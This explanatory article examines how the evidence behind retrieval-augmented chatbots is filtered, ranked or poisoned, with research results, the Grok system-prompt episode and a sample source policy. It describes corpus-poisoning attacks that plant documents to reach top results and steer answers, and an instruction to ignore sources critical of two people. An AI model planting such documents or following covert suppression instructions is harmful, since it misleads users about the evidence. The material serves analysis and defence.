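# Controlling what evidence a retrieval-augmented model is allowed to see

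## How a retrieval-augmented model gets its evidence and who can change it

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that answers a question after receiving related passages from a search step. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020. Web search in ChatGPT and Claude works this way. Retrieval gives a model information that was missing from its training data, such as a hospital's internal guidelines or news published after its training ended. Retraining the model to add this information is slow, and often impossible for a customer without access to its weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters.

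The *evidence set* is the group of passages that the model receives for one question. The *operator* is the party that runs the search step and the model, and can change either. Whoever decides what goes into the evidence set can change the answer without changing the model or blocking any of its output. This control has ordinary uses, since somebody has to choose among millions of pages, but it can also be misused. Most of this control is exercised in steps that the reader of the answer never sees.

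### One question, step by step

Before anyone asks a question, the operator or one of its suppliers gathers a collection of documents, cuts them into passages and builds an *index*, a lookup structure that lets a search run without going through every document each time. If a cut falls in the middle of an argument, the passage can lose the sentence that qualified it.

Publishers can keep their pages out of the collection, usually with robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers (programs that download pages) it does not want. Compliance is voluntary, though a site can also refuse to serve a crawler that identifies itself. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file shut out at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Their list of 63 crawlers includes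 both those that gather training data and those that fetch pages for live answers, so the figure overstates how many reputable sites are missing from any one search index. The difference is still worrying, because a search step that honours every such request will draw on a collection that leans towards less reliable sites. Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers by default and admit only approved ones, according to Southern (2026) in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. In Britain, the competition regulator's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their search content from its generative AI. Google will offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan (2026) in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*.

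An outsider who can publish a web page can try to add to the evidence a model retrieves. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who could add new documents but could not alter the question, the search software or the existing documents. Under keyword search, adding five documents per question, about 0.10% of a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, put at least one of them in the top ten results for every question. The simulated attacker knew each question's exact wording, which real attackers have to guess.

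When the question arrives, the system usually rewrites it before searching. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT might first send an outside search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names one candidate drug. The researcher typed neither "immunotherapy" nor a year, and adding them makes pages with other wording or dates less likely to be found. Saved memories and the user's location can also change the query. Other systems split a compound question and search for each part. The operator controls all of this, and mistakes are hard to notice because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a bad rewrite still produces an answer, but a weaker one with nothing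 in it to show which step went wrong.

The search compares the query with the indexed passages by keyword, by embedding, or both. *Keyword search* looks for shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a weight for each query word that a passage contains. Rare words get more weight, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the score is adjusted for the passage's length. *Embedding search* uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, and the system ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Embedding search finds paraphrases that keyword search misses, but keyword search is more reliable for a rare string such as "CHS-114".

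Many systems therefore merge the two rankings. In the version that Sung and colleagues use, a passage scores 1/(60 + its rank) on each list, and the system adds the two scores. A passage ranked tenth on both lists (2/70, about 0.029) beats one ranked first on one list and fortieth on the other (1/61 + 1/100, about 0.026). All of these scores measure how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether it is true.

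Often the operator does not own the index. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a search supplier, and results can also pass through several companies. *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that Reddit has sued both the AI search company Perplexity and SerpApi, a firm that copies Google's result pages and sells access to them, alleging that Perplexity got Reddit posts that way. Google also sued SerpApi, and in November 2026 the court ruled against Google a second time, giving it 21 days to amend its complaint (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). A product that buys its results from such a supplier could lose part of its evidence because of a lawsuit it is not involved in.

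*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how hard such dependencies are to trace. Around 11 September 2025, Google stopped honouring a setting that let automated tools fetch 100 results at once. At roughly the same time, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 10% to about 2%. Many observers linked the drop to Google's change, but the analytics company Semrush thought the change too small to explain it and suggested that OpenAI might also have rebalanced its sources. In August 2026 Reddit's share fell again, from an average of 3.83% to 0.52%, starting on the day ChatGPT changed how it splits queries. OpenAI gave no public explanation of the first fall, and nobody outside the company knows for certain what caused the second.

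Next, a *reranker* reorders the candidates. A common type, the cross-encoder, takes the query and one passage together and gives the pair a single score. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) credits this with better precision than comparing embeddings. It is also slower, so systems run it only on a shortlist. The operator then keeps only the first *k* passages, called the *top k*. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stored 20 reranked passages per query but gave the model only the first five, so the model did not see the other 15 when it answered.

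Operators can also set rules for the search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes a search function that developers can attach to Claude and restrict with a list of either allowed or blocked domains. In newer versions, Claude also writes and runs code that filters the results before they enter its context, the text the model works from.

Finally, the model receives the remaining passages as part of its prompt and writes an answer with citations. Its weights don't change. Systems that Tang and colleagues call agentic repeat these steps several times, and the model decides what to look up next and when to stop.

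The user sees little of this. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found fewer than ten distinct web addresses in 80% of AI search responses. Developers see more. Anthropic gives them the query, the address and title of each result, and up to 150 characters of each cited text, but encrypts the results' content. Search logs may also be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the pages that models visited with the pages they cited, and found signs that vendors, OpenAI in particular, trim the logs before sharing them.

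### Three means of control

The system gives each passage *d* in the collection *D* a final score *s*(*q*, *d*) for the question *q*. The evidence set *E* is the *k* passages with the highest scores, and there are three ways to change it.

*Source filtering* admits or excludes documents by source or content, either by shrinking *D* before the search or by removing passages from the results afterwards. *Ranking manipulation* leaves *D* unchanged but reorders the candidates to change which ones reach the evidence set. An operator can do this by adjusting *s* or rewording the query. A *planted document* is a text that someone adds to *D* to change a model's answers, which researchers call corpus poisoning.

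*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides attacks on evidence into manipulating its content, poisoning the collection, and manipulating retrieval. It focuses on attackers and has no separate category for an operator who leaves evidence out.

The ways of changing a model's evidence overlap in practice. A planted document has an effect only if it ranks high enough to be retrieved, so planting usually involves manipulating the ranking from outside. Planted documents can also push genuine passages out of the retrieved results. In the keyword-search test by Sung and colleagues, the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 80% to 74% after the planting. Most questions therefore still had some genuine evidence alongside the planted text.

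| Step | Who can intervene | Means | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and indexing | Publisher | Source filtering: blocks crawlers or opts out | robots.txt is public; a block at the server shows only to the crawler |
| Collecting and indexing | Stranger | Planted document | The page itself, and a citation if the model uses it |
| Rewriting the query | Operator | Ranking manipulation | The query, where the operator discloses it |
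| Finding candidates | Outside search supplier | Source filtering, ranking manipulation | Often only a shift in citations over time |
| Reranking and cutting to the top *k* | Operator | Source filtering, ranking manipulation | Domain lists and internal logs, for those with access |
| Answering and citing | Operator | Output control | A refusal, an error or an evasive answer |

### Evidence control and output control

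The last row of the table is a different kind of intervention. If *M* is the model, the answer is *a* = *M*(*q*, *E*), ignoring the randomness in how models pick words. Evidence control replaces *E* with another set *E*′ without changing the model, so the user gets *M*(*q*, *E*′). Output control gives the model *E* unchanged, and either changes *M* or blocks or edits *a*.

Output control tends to leave detectable signs. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, lists the usual ones as refusals, missing key terms and vague or evasive answers. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts only explicit refusals and notes that this excludes omission through selective framing. A model that never received a document has nothing to refuse, and it can answer fluently and coherently from the documents it did receive. An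 audit that counts refusals will therefore largely miss evidence control, which is one reason why detection from the answers alone has firm limits.

Some cases fall between these categories. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers gave models from six providers up to 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts at a time. Two providers hosted in China, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected whole prompts because of particular paragraphs. They returned a visible error that did not identify the offending text, and the researchers needed 105 requests to find Moonshot's triggers by repeatedly halving the set. An operator who builds on such a service has to drop those paragraphs to get any answer, and the omission, unlike the error, is not visible. An instruction to ignore certain sources, like the one xAI's chatbot Grok had for a time in 2025, is also a mixed case because the passages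 may reach the model, but it must treat them as absent. When the model writes its own queries, *E* depends on *M*, so slanted training can produce slanted evidence even if no one interferes with the search.

### Faithful to the sources and still misleading

Changing *E* matters because models often don't fall back on what they already know. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, frequently followed retrieved text that conflicted with their own knowledge, though in some cases they kept the correct answer. Accuracy began to fall when misleading passages made up only a small part of the context. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

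*RAG-Stress* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, edited one statement in a supporting passage to back a specific wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. Models switched more often when the instructions to rely on the documents were strict than when they were soft. This is a problem for operators because strict instructions are also a standard remedy for invented answers.

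Faithfulness, in this field, means that the passages support the answer. It is a relation between *a* and *E*, so even a perfect score doesn't show how *E* relates to everything else on the subject. Suppose that the five passages on CCR8 drugs are all true and report trials in which tumours shrank, but the next five, below the cutoff, report trials that stopped because of side effects. Every sentence in the answer could be accurate and correctly cited, and the researcher would still be misled. *Coverage* is how much of the relevant material the evidence set, or the collection behind it, contains. Checking citations against sources can't measure coverage, because the passages that would reveal the problem were never retrieved.

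### One mechanism, several purposes

A medical service that admits only peer-reviewed journals, a search engine that drops spam, and a company that hides reporting critical of it can all use the same mechanism, a blocked-domain list, and differ only in the domains they put on it. An operator cannot avoid choosing, because keeping only the top *k* results excludes nearly everything. Judging a particular exclusion therefore means asking who made it, by what rule, and whether anyone else can check. A chatbot's answer can obscure both the source and who selected it. Klonick and DiResta observe that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias were never neutral selectors either, but their readers could at least see the source and, in principle, identify the institution that had chosen it.

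Regulators have begun to ask search companies those questions. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which takes effect on 17 December 2026, requires Google to rank organic results for UK users by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it or has opted out of its AI features. It must give at least 30 business days' public notice of ranking changes that publishers could act on, answer requests to reconsider manual actions, and provide a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually excluded from its index. These rules mainly give publishers rights against Google. They do not cover ChatGPT or Claude, and they do not require Google to show readers which passages ranked too low to be used in an answer.

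## Choosing which sources may enter

An operator first has to decide how much text the search may reach. The strictest option is a closed collection of documents that the operator has vetted, and the loosest is the whole public web. Lists of allowed or blocked domains fall between the two. Some operators leave the search open and instead tell the model which sources to prefer or ignore.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two extremes on the same questions. Before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the EU, the researchers put 287 questions to Google's Gemini models twice, once with open web search and once with only the archive of Evrópuvefur, a service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the EU. The state funds Evrópuvefur but does not control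 its content. Five social science students with a background in European affairs made 551 evaluations of 449 of the answers. They scored each answer as a whole and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

### A closed collection

The archive contains about 670 articles on EU matters, which experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. Outsiders cannot add to a closed collection like this, so it protects against fake news sites, spam and most planted documents. When the archive covered a question, the answers were usually good. Where reviewers agreed that an answer addressed the question, they judged it publishable with minor edits in 87% of evaluations for the archive and 72% for web search. Accuracy was similar (89% and 85%). The comparison is rough because the two systems did not answer the same set of questions.

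The archive's weakness was coverage. Its answers addressed the question in only 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% for web search. Of the 179 questions that reviewers checked in both versions, web search alone answered 82 and the archive alone answered 8. Users could usually see this failure, because in 87% of the evaluations where an archive answer fell short, the answer included a notice that the archive did not have enough information.

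Outdated sources are harder to spot. Nobody had updated the archive since 2013, and reviewers flagged at least one source as outdated in 16 of the 262 archive answers they checked (6%). This figure is a poor measure of the archive's overall quality, because "outdated" was the only complaint the review form allowed for archive articles. The researchers treated articles as trustworthy if the editors had approved them, so their results cannot be used to judge whether the editors had chosen a balanced set.

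Keeping such a collection current also takes a lot of work. Evrópuvefur needed 87 contributors to write its original 742 answers, and a service on a live political question would constantly need new ones.

### Allowlists and blocklists

An *allowlist* admits pages only from named domains. It keeps out unknown sites however well their pages match the query, and its material is usually more current than a closed archive's because the listed sites keep publishing. But the operator no longer checks each page, and loses every reliable source that nobody thought to list, such as a small local newspaper or a specialist's blog.

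Selecting sources by domain is also imprecise, because one site can publish material of varying trustworthiness. In the Icelandic evaluation, the news site Vísir received eight flags, although 61% of the public rate it as politically independent. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. An operator who allows the whole domain admits these pieces along with the newsroom's own reporting, which received no such flags.

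Aggregators make choosing sources harder. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, asked five AI models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days before the November 2026 election. Claude used Yahoo more than any other news outlet. Yahoo republishes articles from many other publishers, so allowing Yahoo also allows those articles.

A *blocklist* admits everything except named domains. It keeps nearly all the coverage, but it works only against sources that someone has already identified, and registering a new domain is cheap. Blocking a domain also doesn't block copies of its articles hosted elsewhere, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies in preference to the originals.

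The main model providers offer these lists in different forms. Each request to Anthropic's search tool can use one list or the other, but not both. An entry covers all of a domain's subdomains and can also name a path within a site, so an operator could allow a newspaper's news section without its opinion pages if the newspaper keeps them at separate addresses. According to a September 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, a company can also set a list for its whole organisation, which individual requests can narrow but not widen.

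OpenAI's current search tool supports domain filters, but the older preview version, which remains available for existing products, does not. *Interface WebSearchOptions*, a reference page for the LangChain programming library, gives a limit of 100 allowed domains. The reference page for chatlas, a library from the software company Posit that connects to several providers, lists a blocklist but no allowlist for Google. That page may be out of date, since it also omits OpenAI's blocklist, which developers already use.

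A blocklist may also let through some of the domains on it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported finding blocked domains among the sources in 13 of 213 tests (6%). One report is not enough to show how common this is, but any operator can repeat the check by logging each answer's sources and comparing them with the blocklist.

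The restrictions must also cover every route to the web. According to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*, when the Claude Desktop app runs through another company's service, that company carries out the searches, while a separate network allowlist controls which pages the app may open. An operator who sets only the allowlist has not restricted the search results.

### The open web

Open search can find something on almost any question, including subjects the operator never thought to cover, but it gives the operator no assurance about who wrote the evidence. In Iceland, reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web answers they checked (35%). Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. In their written comments, reviewers most often objected that a source was partisan or an opinion piece. Slightly less often, they complained that the answer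 relied on a second-hand report when the primary source was available.

Most of these judgements come from single reviewers. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to measure agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that the reviewers' own views on the EU may have influenced their decisions. Still, the results suggest that ordinary quality checks would miss much of the problem, because answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from the others in language, scope or freedom from invented claims. Reviewers were less willing to publish the answers with a flagged source (47% against 81%), so an editor's overall judgement catches part of the problem.

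Open search also missed good sources. RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, was never cited in the 287 web answers. Yet in two test runs a few days apart from the main one, with the same model, questions and search tool, RÚV was cited 50 times in each. The main known difference was that the test runs required the model to return its citations in a fixed format. An operator should audit the system exactly as users get it, because a small technical change can alter the mix of sources.

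Some sites disguise what they are. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an investigation for the US public radio network NPR, describes sites of unknown origin that looked like local newspapers and promoted candidates in close races for the House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 test responses, about half the total. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first and cited the Beacon. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting these sites, so a system can search the open web without giving them prominence.

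Chatbots probably use such sites most when few other pages cover the question. Einarsson and colleagues cite research that attributes chatbots' use of a pro-Kremlin network of sites largely to *data voids*, niche questions that few authoritative pages cover. One congressional candidate's plans for affordability may well be a data void, and so are many questions in Icelandic.

### Telling the model which sources to use

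An instruction takes minutes to write and can tell the model to avoid types of content that a domain list cannot single out, such as opinion columns, but it does not restrict the search. Evrópuvefur's web prompt told Gemini to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, and gave it a list of trusted domains to prefer. Listed domains received 21% of citations when the prompt included the list and 12% when it did not. Unlisted sources are not necessarily bad, but an operator who needs to exclude them cannot rely on such a prompt.

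In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Users could find the line because xAI lets anyone read these prompts.

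Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not asked anyone for confirmation. He wrote that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, that Musk was not involved, and that the system was working as it should.

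That last point is only partly convincing. Open prompts did expose the change quickly, but by xAI's own account, a single employee could alter the evidence behind every user's answers without a second person's approval. The exposure also depended on the employee putting the rule in the prompt. A blocklist of domains inside the search software would not have appeared there. The criterion was also unusual because it excluded sources for what they concluded about two people, regardless of how reliable the sources were.

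### Filtering that nobody intends

Even an operator who sets no source lists or instructions searches a web that others have already filtered. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, and this gap opened quickly. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that in September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites excluded an AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 4.6% of the misinformation sites. By January 2024, the reputable share had reached 50%. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites excluded ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages during a conversation.

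The researchers also requested each site's homepage under the names of two AI crawlers to see which sites refused. For ClaudeBot, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. For Anthropic-AI, they were 18.0% and 10.2%. Reputable and misinformation sites therefore differ much more in the restrictions they request than in those they enforce.

Ignoring robots.txt is a poor remedy because publishers can respond by tightening their rules. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was disobeying the file, 26 sites that had given it partial access changed their rules to exclude it completely. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not test which crawlers comply, or whether the gap makes chatbots' answers worse.

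Paywalls have a less predictable effect. In Miyazaki and Thompson's test, Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet, although the paper charges for most of its articles. Fox News describes a ChatGPT answer about Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, that had a paywalled *Bangor Daily News* article as its first source. The paywall evidently did not keep the article out of the answer, but it stopped readers without a subscription from checking the source.

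Licensing deals also affect which sources a product can use. Reddit has data licensing deals with OpenAI and Google, reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million each, according to Klonick and DiResta. A competitor without a deal has to do without the posts or get them indirectly, which is what Reddit accuses Perplexity of doing. A licence does not guarantee that a product will use the source, as the two sharp falls in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit show.

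A source can also remain available after its owner has stopped maintaining it. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that AI writes and edits. Klonick and DiResta report that by late August 2026 it appeared not to have updated any article since 24 April, and xAI had made no announcement about this. Before then, its software had taken a median of about three minutes to decide on a user's suggested edit. An analysis of more than 34,000 pages found no decision on any suggestion for over three months, and more than 13,000 suggestions were waiting.

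Other AI products kept drawing on Grokipedia after the freeze. One estimate puts its citations across AI systems at roughly 356,000, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, though Klonick and DiResta do not specify how many came after the freeze. A domain list cannot catch this kind of decay because the domain stays the same, so the operator has to check whether its reference sources are still being updated.

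Klonick and DiResta use the term *invisible source skew* for the combined effect of the routine decisions AI companies constantly make about which sources to retrieve, maintain or buy. They argue that each decision can be sensible on its own, but that together the decisions reshape what the public learns, and outsiders can neither see nor contest them. The argument also applies to training data. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails, with a bid of $10 million. If the sale goes through, a single AI developer could learn from records that no historian or regulator can consult. By contrast, every edit and dispute on Wikipedia is public, so critics can at least challenge its biases.

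The examples support the word "invisible" better than the word "skew". A skew is a departure from some proper mix of sources, and Klonick and DiResta neither define that mix nor measure whether answers became less accurate when it changed. The proper mix would be hard to define. When Miyazaki and Thompson asked the same question on the same day, most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own campaign sites, while over half of Claude's were to news. Neither mix is obviously correct. But the demand for visibility doesn't depend on knowing the proper mix, because an operator can record why a source dropped out even if nobody knows how often it should appear.

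### How strict to be

Strict curation is most justified when an institution provides answers under its own name. People who consult a public service expect it to stand behind its sources, and the Icelandic results suggest that they can't detect a bad source from the quality of the writing. Telling them that the archive has no answer does less harm than giving them a confident answer from a partisan site.

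Larger tests also raise concerns about open search. The evaluation company Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four popular chatbots (*Introducing NewsBench*). The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT or China's *Global Times*, in 35% of answers on foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The percentage alone overstates the problem, since an answer about Beijing's official position may rightly cite *Global Times*.

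Critics of strict curation reply that it gives editorial power to whoever keeps the list, which Einarsson and colleagues consider an uncomfortable position for a public body. Their own list had this problem because it came from esbvaktin.is, an AI-assisted fact-checking site that also supplied the material for the test questions. The site became the most cited domain in the web answers, and reviewers flagged 10% of those citations. The dispute is also political. Fox News reports that conservatives have complained that chatbots are biased towards left-wing media, and an official allowlist would give them something specific to object to.

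Sound sources do not guarantee a balanced answer. If a closed archive turns users away half the time, many of them will probably ask a general chatbot, whose sources the institution cannot control.

Supporters of open search can point to its coverage and to evidence that models handle bad sources better than expected. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the two faced different tests. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or left a false premise unchallenged, whereas a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page all offered false information. The chatbots also cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them. Well-known propaganda is also probably easier to handle, because a model may recognise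 a famous false story from its training, which won't have covered a new site like the Kalamazoo Beacon.

For most public services, a mixture looks better than either extreme. The system would search the vetted collection first, turn to the web only if that fails, and label any answer that comes from the web. Einarsson and colleagues recommend a similar approach, though they have not tested it, because their reviewers noticed that web search sometimes missed a better article in Evrópuvefur's own archive. A tool that advises hospital staff on drug doses should probably search only the vetted collection, since staff can look up a missing answer elsewhere but might act on a wrong one.

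### A source policy to publish

Readers and publishers can contest only the rules they know about. The policy below is for an imaginary public service similar to Evrópuvefur. Every rule has an owner, and appeals go to someone else. The service would publish its blocklist along with the policy. The owner of a blocked site could then see the entry and move to a new domain, but if the list were secret, an honest publisher could not find out why its pages had disappeared.

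| Rule | Reason | Owner | Date | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search our own archive first and show the date of each article. Withdraw any article that no editor has rechecked for a year. | Articles go out of date without any visible sign. | Archive editor | In force 1 January 2027; review 1 July 2027 | Anyone can report an article to the editor-in-chief, who replies within 10 working days. |
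| If the archive has no answer, search the web and label the answer "from outside sources". | The archive cannot keep up with every new event. | Head of search | In force 1 January 2027; review 1 July 2027 | Users can ask the editor-in-chief to have a topic added to the archive. |
| Block sites that hide who runs them or pose as something else. Never block a source for its opinions or for criticising us or our funders. | Readers should know whose claims they are reading, and we should not be able to hide criticism. | Two editors, who must agree | Each entry shows its date and lapses after 12 months | The site's owner can appeal to an outside panel, which decides within 30 days. |
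| Check outside reference works every quarter. Stop using any that no longer update for questions about current events. | A frozen site can look the same as a maintained one. | Head of search | First check 1 April 2027 | The publisher can send evidence of recent updates to the editor-in-chief. |
| Publish every instruction that tells the model how to treat sources. A second person approves each change. | Otherwise one employee could slant every answer. | Technical lead | Each change appears on the day it takes effect | Anyone can object to the outside panel. |
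| List important sources that we cannot reach, with the cause: crawler block, paywall or licence. | Readers might otherwise assume that the missing evidence does not exist. | Publisher liaison officer | Updated every quarter from 1 January 2027 | Publishers can ask the editor-in-chief to correct an entry or arrange access. |

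## Checking what the ranking favours

A document can satisfy every rule in a source policy and still never reach the model. Suppose the search for CCR8 drugs finds ten admissible passages and the operator keeps the five with the highest scores. The scores here are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug maker's press release: tumours shrank | 0.840 |
| 2 | News report based on the press release | 0.810 |
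| 3 | Conference abstract: tumours shrank | 0.790 |
| 4 | Overview of CCR8 drugs | 0.760 |
| 5 | Investor newsletter | 0.742 |
| 6 | Registry entry: trial stopped because of side effects | 0.738 |
| 7 | Interview with a trial doctor | 0.710 |
| 8 | Patient group's report on side effects | 0.680 |
| 9 | Older overview | 0.640 |
| 10 | Study in mice | 0.600 |

The registry entry misses the evidence set by 0.004. If its score rose by 0.005, it would replace the newsletter, and the answer could mention that a trial had stopped. A reworded query or a new version of the embedding model could easily change a score by that much. The mouse study could gain 0.1 and the model would still not see it. Small biases in a ranking therefore matter most near the cutoff, and an operator can find them there only if the system logs the passages just below the cutoff and their scores.

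The model then makes a second selection, and may base its answer on two of the five passages and ignore the rest. When a source rarely appears in answers, the operator should first check the log to see how often its passages reached the evidence set. If they seldom did, the ranking is the cause. If they did but the model didn't use them, the cause is the model's tendency to favour some passages over others.

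### Three tests

A *label swap* keeps the texts fixed and exchanges their source names and addresses. If the model's choice follows the label, the source is affecting the choice. A *content swap* keeps the labels in place and changes the texts, for example by replacing a passage that answers the question with one that doesn't. A model that keeps choosing the same source after this swap is giving the content too little weight.

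*Rotation* separates both effects from position. With five passages, the operator runs the question five times, moving the last passage to the top after each run, so that each passage appears once in every position. This is necessary because the order of the passages can change the model's ranking. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to rank products and services from search excerpts, then shuffled the excerpts and asked again. Items in well-known categories, such as family SUVs, moved by an average of 2.3 places, while those in niche categories, such as law firms in Toronto, moved by 4.15.

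The same tests work for search, with some adjustments. Embedding search and cross-encoders score each passage separately, so the order of the candidates cannot affect the scores, and a label matters only if the indexed text includes it. The most useful test for these methods is to reword a passage without changing its meaning and see how far it moves in the ranking. A reranker that reads the whole list at once needs all three tests.

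Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for observing which ones it favours. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases and found that the two were opposite in 38 of them.

### What models prefer among the passages they receive

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and things, so that the models could not know the right answer. Each model first chose between the two facts without any source, then again with each fact attributed to an invented source. The preference score is the change in the probability of an answer once the sources appear:

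preference = *P*(answer A, with sources) − *P*(answer A, without sources)

Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This order is reasonable when nothing else is known, but repetition easily overturned it. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, every model favoured it over a government agency's single statement. When the claim appeared once under the names of two users, the models still favoured the government agency. Repeating the text therefore changed their answers, while the number of people behind the claim hardly mattered. This is a practical problem for web search, where many sites republish the same article.

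The invented facts make the result clean, but real claims differ in plausibility. The result is also limited because the models had to pick an option without reasoning step by step.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models three real news articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to pick the best. It then hid or swapped the outlets' names. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and the preference largely followed the name. An article from a right-leaning outlet did better when it was labelled as coming from a left-leaning or centrist one. An audit that looked only at which articles a model chose could mistake this for a preference about political content.

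Some source preferences are sensible. In a separate test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. Other preferences look like failures to recognise the source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle. If models recognise sources by surface features such as names, an impostor with a convincing name may also benefit.

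In both studies, the researchers chose the passages for the model. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead let 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, run their own web searches for 4,822 requests about shopping, accommodation and academic papers. A separate model that could not see the sources judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, using rotation to remove the effect of position.

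Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains, and the models largely agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, while only two preferred Target, a similar shop. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

Song and colleagues then paired results so that one met exactly one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the model selected the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). This fell to 2% when the sources were reversed, and was 19% when the model had no clear preference between them. A source's reputation could therefore outweigh a requirement the user had stated.

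Swapping the labels confirmed that the names themselves matter. The same product was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to win under a preferred shop's name than under an avoided one's. The effect was smaller for accommodation (3 to 24 points) and for papers (9 to 21). In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

Some of this may be reasonable guesswork. When a search result omitted the price, the stated reason for a model's choice was sometimes that the shop was usually cheap. A careful human shopper might make the same guess, but would probably open the page to check.

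### Which fixes worked

| Fix | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model not to favour any source | Khan and colleagues | Little effect; sometimes a stronger skew |
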